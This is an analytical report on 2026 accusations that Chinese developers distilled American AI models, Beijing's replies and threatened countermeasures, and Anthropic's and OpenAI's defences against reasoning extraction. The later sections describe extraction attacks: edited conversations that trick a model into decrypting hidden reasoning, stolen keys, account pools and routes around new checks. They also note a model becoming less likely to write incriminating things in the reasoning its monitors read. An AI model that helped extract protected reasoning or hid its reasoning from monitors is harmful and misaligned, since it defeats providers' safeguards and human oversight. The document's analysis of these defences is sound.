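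The companies' totals, and their view of how much distillation matters, deserve more scepticism than the rest of what they reported. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) pointed out that the disclosures do not measure the role of distillation in China's wider AI sector. The companies' embarrassing admissions are easier to believe. Anthropic and OpenAI admitted that outsiders had extracted reasoning the companies were trying to protect, and Anthropic admitted that its largest known distiller kept going for months.

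The two companies' reports corroborate each other most strongly on Moonshot. Both reported that Moonshot was extracting protected reasoning from their models in the summer of 2026, and they described closely related methods. Because each company was examining its own systems, it is very likely that somebody was doing this to both. It is less certain that they identified Moonshot independently. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, and Anthropic had publicly accused Moonshot again three weeks before OpenAI did. The similar methods don't identify Moonshot either, since outside researchers found a similar weakness and reported it to OpenAI in August.

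The February accusations against DeepSeek may have been more independent, because they came before Bloomberg's report of organised sharing. Just Security treats OpenAI's memo to Congress as corroborating the pattern Anthropic described. But in February Anthropic was already comparing some of its findings with other companies.

Anthropic's accusations overlap with the agencies' less than the timing of their publications suggests. Both accuse DeepSeek and Alibaba, but the agencies date that conduct to 2025 or earlier, while Anthropic dates it to the summer of 2026. Only the agencies name StepFun, and only Anthropic names Xiaomi and SenseTime. Their accounts match closely only on Z.AI, which both accuse of taking step-by-step reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 by the middle of 2026, though Anthropic may simply have been the agencies' source. The agencies also say Z.AI distilled OpenAI's GPT-5.5,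 which could be the unnamed American model in Anthropic's hacking case. If it is, and if the agencies' information came from OpenAI, then Anthropic and OpenAI would have seen different parts of the same operation. Neither company has confirmed this.

Google does not appear to have published a comparable report in September. In February it called attempts to clone Gemini intellectual-property theft, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, but it did not name a Chinese developer. xAI does not appear to have made any public statement about distillation of Grok, although the agencies list Grok models among those that DeepSeek and Moonshot distilled. The claim that particular Chinese companies distilled Gemini and Grok therefore rests on the advisory alone.

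## China's reply and its warning of countermeasures

Beijing answered the joint advisory twice on 9 September. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, told reporters that the United States should refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and that China's AI was the result of "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Late that evening the Commerce Ministry, which speaks for Beijing on trade measures, gave a longer reply. It defended distillation as a way for AI models to learn from one another, which is slightly at odds with Mao's claim of self-reliance.

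### The July and September statements

Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) prints the Commerce Ministry's full response in Chinese with an unofficial English translation. The ministry said the accusation of "industrial-scale" distillation had "neither a factual nor a legal basis". It accused Washington of applying double standards, seeking an industry monopoly in the name of fighting distillation, and using state power to suppress competition.

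Near the end of its reply, the ministry offered "constructive and professional discussions", then warned that China "will resolutely take countermeasures" if the United States moves to hold back Chinese AI developers "under the pretext of cracking down on distillation". The ministry did not threaten to retaliate for the advisory itself, which only made accusations and gave advice. Sanctions or a ban on Chinese models would presumably meet the condition. It is less clear whether Beijing would retaliate if American companies merely followed the agencies' advice and gave suspected distillers worse answers.

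The ministry (MOFCOM) had issued an earlier warning on 27 July, after US officials threatened to investigate and sanction Chinese developers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated that statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States* and describes it as the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusations about Kimi K3. The ministry also published its own English version.

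| | 27 July | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| What would trigger a response | Any action that does "substantive harm" to China's interests | Action to suppress Chinese AI companies in the name of fighting distillation |
| Promised response | "All necessary measures" | "Countermeasures" |
| US companies' distillation of Chinese models | "It is understood" that many do it | The companies' own research reports disclose it |
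| Release dates of Chinese and US models | Very close, which the US ignores | Not mentioned |
| US companies' terms of use | Not mentioned | Unfair, especially the regional limits |

The ministry's wording did harden. "All necessary measures" is a stock phrase that commits it to no particular action, whereas the Chinese word for countermeasures, 反制 in Xinhua's text, means hitting back, and Chinese law uses it for retaliatory sanctions. But "all necessary measures" had never excluded retaliation, and the ministry's more explicit threat applied in narrower circumstances. The ministry also returned to the milder phrase on 20 October, when it replied to new American restrictions and sanctions without announcing countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

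### A neutral technique and unfair terms

US officials do not dispute the ministry's premise that distillation is a common and neutral technique. The NSA, CISA and FBI object to Chinese companies allegedly using transfer stations and other hidden routes to access American models, in breach of the terms of use. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) pointed out that the Foreign Ministry did not dispute the agencies' account of how the requests travelled, or their claim that teams of developers shared premium subscriptions.

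The Commerce Ministry did not dispute these details either, but it attacked the terms. It called the regional limits 霸王条款, literally "overlord clauses", a Chinese consumer term for one-sided small print. This is a better argument than the one about neutrality because it concerns what the two sides disagree about. Chinese developers cannot buy access to Claude on any terms, even if they apply openly.

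Companies are normally free to choose their customers, though, and ending the regional limits would not make distillation permissible, because the ban on training competing models would remain. That ban applies to American customers too. Beijing's own internet controls also block ChatGPT, which weakens any demand it makes for open access.

The ministry added that distillation helps to close development gaps and brings the benefits of AI to developing countries. Cheap open-weight models probably do help poorer countries. The American companies would object that such models are cheap partly because someone else paid for the research, but that does not contradict the ministry's point.

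CSET noted a tension in the ministry's July statement, which flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. The two claims could both be true, but the second makes the denial less convincing, because the ministry gives no reason why Chinese companies would avoid a practice it considers normal and useful. In September the ministry did not explicitly say that none of the six companies had trained on Claude or GPT.

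### Missing evidence and missing law

Beijing's complaint about evidence is partly right. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, made the strongest version of it, saying that the agencies "provided no evidence". The agencies published detailed conclusions and Anthropic has published counts, but neither has released the underlying logs.

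Still, the ministry rebutted none of the accusers' many specific claims, even though some of the dates in the advisory's DeepSeek entry are impossible. Pointing out the mistake would have meant discussing what DeepSeek did and when, which the ministry may have preferred to avoid. The Next Web suggested another reason for the silence: Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI later that month, and neither government would have gained from a detailed argument beforehand about who had trained on whose outputs.

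The Chinese companies also have training data and server records that could show the accusations are false. They could let an independent auditor examine these without making them public. They have no duty to prove their innocence, but a reply of "no evidence" would be more convincing from a company that had offered such an audit.

The ministry's claim of "no legal basis" does not distinguish between two charges, and it is stronger against the one made by some American officials than against the one made by the agencies. Kratsios called Moonshot's conduct "stealing proprietary US technology", and Helberg called it a heist of intellectual property. According to Shen, several AI experts objected that a model's output is not under copyright. But in the summary of the advisory, the agencies allege violations of the companies' terms of use, and a breach of contract does not depend on copyright.

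### Close release dates

In July the ministry argued that Chinese models were very close to the leading American ones, and that some were already ahead in certain abilities. It mentioned front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website, very likely referring to Kimi K3. Li (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, reports that K3 topped the Frontend Code Arena ranking for this skill with 1,679 points, and was the first open model to beat all the closed ones.

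The release dates are evidence against K3 being based on Claude Fable 5, but not against late additions from Fable or the use of older Claude models. By September the accusations covered six companies and almost two years, so the gap between two releases in the summer of 2026 had become a minor issue. That may be why the ministry dropped the argument about timing.

Moonshot's lead in front-end coding is harder to explain by copying, because a student model that only imitates its teacher's answers will not usually surpass the teacher. First place in one ranking therefore shows that Moonshot did substantial work of its own. It does not rule out the use of Claude, since a developer can distil another company's model first and then improve its own with reinforcement learning.

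### American companies and Chinese models

The ministry named no examples, but its claim that American companies distil Chinese models is true. In July 2025 Nvidia released OpenReasoning-Nemotron, a family of reasoning models. It said openly that it had made them by further training versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft trained Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small model released in April 2025, on mathematical solutions from R1. Three months before that release, news outlets had reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had improperly obtained OpenAI's output.

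Nvidia and Microsoft both had permission. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the licensed work, and explicitly said developers could use R1 to train other models. The Qwen2.5 models that Nvidia used are under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. If OpenAI's suspicion about R1 is correct, Nvidia and Microsoft may also have indirectly trained on some of ChatGPT's output.

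American companies also build products directly on the weights of Chinese models, which is not distillation. In March 2026 the programming-tool company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A user noticed Kimi's name in the software, and Cursor then confirmed the model's origin. Moonshot's licence allows commercial use but requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the Kimi name prominently. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it had access to Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, an American hosting service. One of Cursor's founders admitted that the company should have credited Kimi at the start.

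These cases answer the accusation of double standards fairly well. Nvidia and Microsoft used models whose owners had invited them to do so, while Anthropic and OpenAI had forbidden what they accuse the Chinese companies of doing. The ministry could reply that this only shows that China is the more generous country, and it did say that China encourages openness while Washington turns shared resources into "the exclusive preserve of a handful of companies". That is a reasonable criticism of the American companies' business model, but it does not mean they should lose the right to set conditions on their own service.

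In July the ministry said that some large US multinationals wanted American companies to be free to use Chinese open models. If it meant the open letter that Nvidia, Microsoft and others had signed three days earlier, it slightly overstated their position, because the letter did not mention China.

### The charge of hypocrisy

Some Americans accuse US AI companies of a different double standard, which the ministry did not mention in either statement. The companies trained their models on books, articles and artwork without asking the people who made them, and now complain that others are training on their models' output. Authors and publishers have filed many lawsuits over the use of their work. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one of them, brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

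The American reply, as The Next Web summarised it, is that the Chinese companies circumvented access controls while the American ones scraped the open web. It called this a real distinction but a narrower one than the agencies' framing suggests. The pirated books make it narrower still, because their authors had not agreed to have them put online. A second American defence is that a model trained on a million books does something different from any of the books, while a model trained on Claude's answers does the same job as Claude and competes for the same customers. The judge in the authors' case accepted a version of the first half of this argument, ruling that training on books could be fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Many illustrators and translators would say that AI models compete for their customers too.

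The charge of hypocrisy does more to reduce sympathy for the American companies than to cast doubt on their accusations. How Anthropic got its books has no bearing on whether Moonshot used thousands of false accounts to copy Claude's reasoning.

### Security or monopoly

The ministry also objected that by having security agencies issue the advisory, Washington had tied the interests of "certain companies and capital" to national security. Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, had made a similar argument in June about Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba, eleven weeks before Anthropic accused SenseTime as well. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian as calling the accusation a "kick away the ladder" tactic.

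According to Chen and Li, the agencies answer that distilled models could strengthen Chinese military and cyberattack capabilities. That would make distillation a security matter even if it also costs Anthropic money. But the ministry has a point about whose interests the policy serves, because in July nearly 200 American startups opposed a ban on Chinese models, and several of the largest technology companies warned against restricting open-weight models in general. A crackdown would protect the companies that sell access to leading models but somewhat disadvantage those that buy it.

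The ministry attributed the whole campaign to American anxiety, and remarks by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent offer evidence both for and against that claim. ABC News reports that on the day of the advisory, Bessent said the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. Chen and Li cite a report from the same day in which he warned that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this".

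### What the six companies said

The companies themselves have said very little. ABC News reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the advisory, and The Next Web knew of no public rebuttal by any of the six. Alibaba had also ignored questions about Anthropic's accusation in June, even from the *Global Times*, which was preparing a sympathetic article.

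Moonshot came closest to offering a defence, and did so before the advisory appeared. On 21 July, the day before Kratsios accused the company by name, Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, denied rumours that K3 was a distilled model. According to Li, Huang said the improvement came from original changes to the model's architecture, not from distilling existing models. One technique he described was a new training algorithm said to get as much from 20 trillion tokens as earlier methods got from 40 trillion, which would halve the computation needed.

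If these claims are right, they explain how Moonshot could afford to train such a large model. The company could still have fine-tuned it on Claude's answers afterwards, which Huang did not address. Li also reports that Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI, publicly attacked K3 because open-weight models reduce the commercial return on leading ones, but acknowledged that distillation could not account for its performance. The only other reply from Moonshot was an employee's joke about training K3 in 15 days.

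DeepSeek has answered one of the older accusations. In documents published with their September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek's researchers stated that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model had been trained on web pages, some of which contained text generated by OpenAI's models. This denial is more precise than anything the Chinese government has said, but it does not cover later versions of DeepSeek's models or the Claude, Gemini and Grok models on the agencies' list.

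StepFun, MiniMax and Z.AI do not appear to have given any public account of where their training examples came from.

### What countermeasures could mean

The Commerce Ministry did not name a law, target or type of measure in its September warning. Anything more specific is an inference from Beijing's past actions, including two in the summer of 2026 in other disputes with Washington.

On 22 June, after the United States added companies to its list of "Chinese military companies", the ministry banned exports of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to ten American entities. On the same day, the Finance Ministry barred government bodies from buying the products of 46 American companies, according to MOFCOM (2026). On 5 August Beijing responded to a series of American restrictions on Chinese technology and to the addition of over 40 Chinese entities to a forced-labour list five days earlier.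 It tightened controls on exports of drones and drone parts to the United States, placed seven American entities on a list of targets for countermeasures, and opened a security investigation into imported printers and copiers. MOFCOM called the package "restrained in general" and promised further measures if Washington introduced new restrictions.

In both cases Beijing responded to American lists with lists of its own. If the US imposes sanctions over distillation, Beijing might similarly add a few American AI companies to one of its several lists.

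The Commerce Ministry can use its unreliable entity list, which dates from 2020, to bar a foreign company from trading with China or investing there. In October 2025 it added TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes apart Huawei's processors to find out who made the components. The listing prohibited people and organisations in China from doing business with the firm or sending it data. One reason the ministry gave was that the entities it listed had "assisted foreign governments in suppressing Chinese enterprises". Beijing could easily give the same reason for listing an AI company that reports its Chinese competitors to the US government.

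The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 goes further by allowing the government to freeze a target's property in China, forbid dealings with it, and refuse visas to its executives and their families. In December 2025 the Foreign Ministry used the law against 20 American defence companies and ten executives because of arms sales to Taiwan. This was mostly symbolic, since companies that arm Taiwan sell little to China. The law also prohibits anyone from helping to carry out a foreign country's discriminatory restrictions on Chinese companies, and lets the injured company sue in a Chinese court. If Washington sanctioned Moonshot, the company could sue an American firm with offices in Shanghai for complying.

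Export controls on critical minerals are the strongest of these tools. In October 2025 Beijing announced broad new controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. The ministry said the controls were meant to protect world peace and prevent proliferation, according to a bilingual text of its statement on NetEase, a Chinese web portal. The rules required case-by-case approval for exports used to make advanced chips or to develop AI with potential military uses. President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. After he met Xi at the end of the month, China suspended the controls for a year. The United States dropped the tariff threat and suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Beijing has never won a concession of that kind by listing an individual company. But mineral controls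 also hurt Chinese exporters and buyers in other countries, so they would be a disproportionate response to sanctions on one or two AI developers.

Beijing can also have a regulator investigate an American company. In December 2024, a week after the United States tightened its chip controls, China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia over an acquisition it had completed in 2020. In September 2025, during trade talks between the two governments, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law. It did not announce a fine at the time, so the threat of one remained for the next round of talks.

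Most of these tools would have little effect on Anthropic and OpenAI, which do not offer their services in China and so have few sales there to lose. To do serious harm, Beijing would have to punish American companies with substantial business in China, such as Nvidia and Microsoft, both of which had signed the letter against restricting open-weight models.

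## The defences Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in October and November 2026

While Washington and Beijing exchanged warnings, the two American companies that had complained most were making their models harder to distil. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) appeared on 12 October, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November. Both companies concentrated on protecting reasoning traces, partly because a student model can learn much more from them than from answers. A company can also hide the traces and still sell its product, whereas it has to provide the answers customers pay for.

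### How much a full trace is worth

Anthropic tried to measure what a distiller gains from seeing a model's full reasoning. According to 许's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the company trained one student model on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summarised traces, then compared them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model solves a problem if its changes to the code make the project's tests pass. The student trained on full traces scored 80.4% and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

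That is 402 problems against 359, a gap of 8.6 points. Chance would typically produce about a third of that with 500 problems, so the gap is probably real. How much it matters depends on the student's score before distillation, which the paper does not give. If the student started at 40%, hiding the traces would be a weak defence, because the summaries alone gave it 31.8 of the 40.4 points it could gain from full traces, or nearly four-fifths. If it started at 70%, hiding them would be a strong defence, because the summaries gave it 1.8 of 10.4 points, about a sixth.

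OpenAI made a similar comparison using programming and defensive security tasks. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that student models trained on exact traces did better than those trained on high-level summaries, but does not give the scores. OpenAI trained the students with supervised fine-tuning and then a light round of reinforcement learning. This makes the experiment more realistic, because a company building a competitive model would rarely stop after fine-tuning.

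OpenAI had a particular reason to test security skills. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was the company's first model to reach the level of hacking ability it classes as "Critical". The ability to find unknown flaws can be used to repair or exploit them.

Both companies were already hiding their models' reasoning traces, so they had an interest in finding that traces are valuable for training other models. But academic experiments with smaller student models also suggest that they are, and a full trace probably teaches a student model more than a summary does.

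### Locking Claude's earlier reasoning

Anthropic's main new defence, preserved thinking, changes how its API handles multi-turn conversations. Each time the customer's software sends a new message, it also resends the earlier messages, the instructions to the model and the list of tools the model may use. It includes Claude's earlier reasoning in encrypted blocks that the customer cannot read. *Preserved thinking* explains that a customer could get Claude to decrypt and print this reasoning by altering the part of the conversation that preceded a block.

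The API now checks that each reasoning block comes back with the same messages, instructions and tools that produced it, and returns an error if they differ. A developer can choose to have the affected blocks removed instead, in which case Claude answers without seeing that earlier reasoning.

Anthropic also restricted which models and accounts can use a block. 许 reports that older Claude models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones, so a distiller can't take a trace from a well-protected model and extract it through one with weaker protection. On some models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account in the same organisation, can use it.

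| Claude model | Preserved thinking applies to | Reasoning tied to the account that created it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2 | All API accounts | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Accounts opened since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 | Accounts opened since 31 August 2026 | No |

Tying reasoning to an account makes bans more effective. Previously, a distiller could collect thousands of conversations, lose the account, and extract the reasoning later through a new one. Now the reasoning blocks are useless once Anthropic closes the account. The rule may also reduce the value of conversations that resellers record and sell, because buyers cannot extract the reasoning in them.

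The exemption for older accounts is an obvious gap. Anthropic says it started with new accounts because distillation-related abuse was most concentrated among them, and it dropped the exemption for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On the other four models, the exemption gives distillers a reason to seek older accounts. Anthropic has accused transfer stations of using API keys stolen from legitimate customers, and some of those customers presumably opened their accounts before 31 August.

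Claude Opus 4.8, the teacher in Anthropic's experiment, is not on the list of models with preserved thinking. A distiller who uses this slightly older model may therefore face weaker defences, although Anthropic could be protecting it in other ways.

### Blocked requests and who pays for them

With preserved thinking, a customer can still try to persuade Claude to reveal its reasoning. Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to detect and block these attempts. Such systems usually run a lightweight check on everything and a more careful one on whatever looks suspicious. According to 许, Anthropic says the classifier is almost as robust as its safeguards against helping with biological weapons and has a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

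A false-positive rate is normally the share of legitimate requests that a classifier wrongly flags. At 0.1%, one million legitimate requests would produce 1,000 wrongly blocked ones:

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

Anthropic says it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, or fewer than 1,000 per million. But Claude handles far more than a million requests a day. Anthropic says the traffic it attributed to Alibaba alone peaked at nearly three million requests a day, so Anthropic could be wrongly blocking many thousands every day.

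The rate also matters more to customers who run agents, because one task can take dozens of requests. If each of 50 requests has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance that at least one will be is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

In practice, the errors probably cluster among customers whose work resembles an extraction attempt, such as researchers studying how models reason. Most other customers probably never see an error.

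Anthropic also sets tighter usage limits for accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning. On 24 September it resumed charging for requests that a safeguard blocks, provided that the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, which makes repeated attempts more expensive. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a request costs 10 cents, and one extraction attempt in a hundred succeeds while the rest are blocked. Each extracted trace then costs the distiller 10 cents if blocked requests are free, or $10 if they are charged.

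Charging for blocked requests adds at most 0.1% to honest customers' bills on average, because at most one request in a thousand is wrongly blocked. Paying for a mistaken refusal is still irritating, and a block in the middle of a long task can lose the customer work worth much more than the fee.

### How Anthropic measured the fall

Anthropic reports "early evidence" that its new methods have reduced the amount of data that distillers harvest by about 90% to 99%. A 90% cut would leave a distiller with ten times as much data as a 99% cut.

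News reports described the figure more narrowly than Anthropic's summary of its own post, which says the company has reduced "the rate of distillation" by more than 90%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Anthropic as saying that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" was 10 to 100 times lower. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction*, calls the change a reduction in suspected extraction. A measure of extracted reasoning would miss a distiller who switched to collecting finished programs, which is still distillation.

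To produce such a figure, Anthropic must identify the distillers' traffic and estimate how much reasoning they obtained, so the figure omits any extraction it does not detect. Suppose distillers used to extract 100 million reasoning tokens a day, all of which Anthropic detected. If they now extract 5 million by the old methods and 20 million by a new one that Anthropic has not discovered, it would report a fall of 95% when the real fall was 75%.

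The figures also cover a short period. The first accounts subject to preserved thinking opened on 31 August and Anthropic published its results six weeks later, so distillers had little time to adapt. Some campaigns may have ended during those weeks anyway, since a developer needs less new data once it has finished training a model.

Extraction probably still fell a great deal. Anthropic closed a specific and widely known weakness, and distillers who relied on it would have lost most of their supply at once. It is less certain that the remaining extraction is harmless. If exchanges also fell by 99%, the 151 million that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would drop to about 1.5 million, which is still a lot of training material.

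### OpenAI's test with attacking models

OpenAI tested its defences by attacking them. Like Anthropic, it had cause to worry about reasoning from earlier in a conversation, because in July it had disrupted a campaign to extract protected reasoning. O'Shei writes that OpenAI's API now ties that reasoning to the messages before it, and automatically drops the reasoning if a user or agent edits any of those messages. Classifiers also check the text that a model sends to outside software, where reasoning could leak without appearing in the answer. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, adds that OpenAI trained its models to resist extraction, put classifiers on both requests and responses, and isolated API sessions from one another.

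DoNews reports that OpenAI used six attacking models to test how often extraction succeeded. The last two columns below give the average number of attempts a distiller would need for one success, assuming each percentage is the chance of success per attempt and attempts are independent.

| Target of the attack | Success against GPT-6 Astra | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra | Attempts per success, GPT-6 Astra | Attempts per success, GPT-6.2 Astra |
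|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from earlier requests | 54.0% | 0.2% | About 2 | 500 |
| Reasoning about the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | About 4 | About 111 |

Reasoning from earlier in a conversation used to be easier to extract than reasoning about the current request, but it is now harder. The API can remove earlier reasoning whenever someone has edited the conversation, but the model needs its reasoning about the current request. To protect that current reasoning, OpenAI has to rely on the model's training and on classifiers, which are less dependable than a rule in the API.

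At a success rate of 0.9%, a distiller could still collect 9,000 traces from a million attempts, but would have trouble making that many attempts unnoticed. Low success rates make distillers send more requests, which makes their accounts easier to find.

The 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra is alarming because OpenAI released the model more than a month after it disrupted the July campaign, in which the operators had exploited a bug that OpenAI later fixed. OpenAI's own attackers could still extract earlier reasoning more than half the time. Perhaps the fix covered only one of several methods, or OpenAI tested the model without some of the protections around it.

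OpenAI's results are averages from an internal test, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). A low average can hide a method of attack that still works often. If the test used 100 equally common methods, an overall success rate of 0.2% could mean that every method works once in 500 attempts, or that one works 20% of the time and the other 99 never do. In the second case, a distiller who found the working method would use only that one and succeed in about 20% of attempts.

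OpenAI's test is better controlled than Anthropic's estimate, because OpenAI knows how many attacks it made and how many worked. But OpenAI chose the models that carried out the attacks, and a company that has spent months collecting GPT's reasoning may know methods that these models did not try. Anthropic's figure comes from real distillers, but it can only estimate how much they took in total. Both companies' claims would be more convincing if they let an outside group attack their models and publish the results.

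### Account bans and shared warnings

Both companies also continued to close accounts. 许 reports that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack. DoNews gives a much higher figure for OpenAI, thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week during 2026. Even at 5,000 a week, OpenAI would have closed about 230,000 accounts by the time of its post.

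These numbers mostly reflect how easily distillers open new accounts. If OpenAI is still closing thousands every week after almost a year, the operators must be replacing them quickly. The speed of bans is a better measure than their number. Anthropic attributed an average of 1.6 million exchanges a day to Alibaba, through pools in which it counted at least 5,000 accounts, or at most about 320 exchanges per account per day. At that pace, an account banned after two hours yields fewer than 30 exchanges, which may not make it worth setting up. Anthropic says some of its bans were that fast, but not how many.

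The companies also tried to make new accounts harder to get. In February Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, which it said people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. These programmes exist to make access easier, and tighter checks can burden legitimate users, such as students who have to supply more documents. In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026) described a general trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use.

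Sharing information can make each ban more useful. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and according to DoNews, OpenAI also shares indicators with the industry. These are details that may help another company recognise the same operation, such as a network address, a payment method or a recurring pattern in the requests. Companies can share them without revealing their customers' conversations, but the indicators go out of date because operators can change cards and addresses.

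Cooperation with cloud providers matters because distillers do not always get access to models directly from the developer. Anthropic applies preserved thinking to Claude customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as on its own platform. Otherwise, a distiller could have avoided the new checks by buying access to Claude through one of those services.

### What the defences cost honest customers

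Preserved thinking breaks some legitimate software. Agents that work for hours often summarise the older parts of a conversation to save space, and Anthropic says this is probably the most common reason customers will have to change their software. Inserting reminders into earlier messages or switching tools during a session can also cause errors. Anthropic now offers its own ways to summarise a conversation and change tools, though both were in beta when it described them.

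Developers who do not want to rewrite anything can set the API to drop the affected reasoning. Anthropic recommends this only as a temporary fix, warning that it can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude writes, presumably because Claude has to redo that reasoning. Customers who do adapt get faster and cheaper requests, because the API can reuse more of its previous processing when earlier messages stay the same.

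Anthropic gave up what it called meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' requests, which amounted to trillions of tokens, 许 reports. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $10 million. The company acknowledged that AI companies often have an incentive not to block distillers, because defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers. Anthropic has also said that some transfer stations paid with fake or stolen credit cards, so it might not have kept all of the revenue from these requests.

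Customers who run agents have a more serious complaint. O'Shei argues that they pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them to follow what an agent is doing. O'Shei concedes that the reasoning is not always reliable, but says it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. Without it, a customer may discover the problem only after the agent has deleted something important.

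The complaint applies more to the older policy of hiding reasoning traces than to the new measures. Customers already had no legitimate way to read Claude's encrypted reasoning before preserved thinking was introduced. But the new defences make the companies less likely to change that policy, since they are now investing heavily in keeping traces secret.

Customers can still see what an agent does, including the commands it runs and the files it changes, while providers can also see its reasoning. OpenAI says it monitors full traces when it uses GPT-6 Astra internally, and that it monitors all external tool-using deployments of the model for misaligned behaviour (actions that go against what its developers or users intended). This monitoring partly makes up for what customers cannot see, but a provider may not know that a particular customer never wants an agent to touch the payroll database.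 A customer who could read the trace might notice the agent planning to do so.

OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating things in its reasoning. If that trend continues, customers lose less by not seeing the reasoning. The trend also weakens the argument that the provider's monitoring can replace customers' own.

### What a distiller can still get

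Anthropic said it published its methods partly to show other developers, platforms and hosting services that effective defences were possible, 许 reports. It warned that attackers who could no longer extract Claude's reasoning would otherwise move to models with weaker protection. Z.AI allegedly did so earlier in the year, when it gave up on Claude Fable and turned to a competitor's model. A developer that leaves a comparable model's reasoning exposed could therefore undo much of what Anthropic and OpenAI have achieved, and would earn fees from the distillers.

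Distillers can also train a student model on answers without the reasoning, which can still improve it, as CNAS (2026) explains. The defences do even less to stop distillers from using a model to grade outputs, because a classifier that looks for leaked reasoning isn't designed to block a score.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) doubt that hiding full traces achieves much. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, they point out that most studies test a student model immediately after distillation, although a real developer would go on to train it with reinforcement learning. They found that some defences that looked effective at first stopped working after this extra training, and that simple attacks using data easily available through current APIs improved a student's reasoning as much as more sophisticated attacks that extracted the full hidden traces.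 They conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if it leaks enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately.

A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning can strengthen successful attempts only if the student sometimes succeeds. Suppose a student makes 16 independent attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the student solves only 1.6% of problems at least once, so training has few successes to reinforce. If imperfect distilled data raises the chance to 10%, the student solves 81% of problems at least once. It can then learn from its own successes, so the distilled reasoning only has to be good enough to get it started.

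This appears to contradict OpenAI's experiment, in which students with exact traces kept their advantage after reinforcement learning. But OpenAI used only a light round of reinforcement learning, and a longer one might have closed the gap. The tasks may also matter, because security work often takes many steps and is harder to score than a mathematical problem, so reinforcement learning gets less feedback and a good example is more valuable. Both findings could be right if full traces save a developer time and computing power on the hardest tasks but are not indispensable.

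Javaheri and colleagues published their paper in September, before the two companies announced their defences, so some of the data the paper relied on may now be harder to get. But OpenAI and Anthropic cannot withhold everything that a distiller could use to reconstruct reasoning, because a good answer often explains how the model reached it. The companies could make their models explain less, but that would make answers harder for users to understand or check.

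### Spoiling and marking the text

Other researchers have tried to make a model's text less useful for training, or to mark it so that the owner can recognise another model trained on it. US security agencies similarly advise altering responses to suspected distillers.

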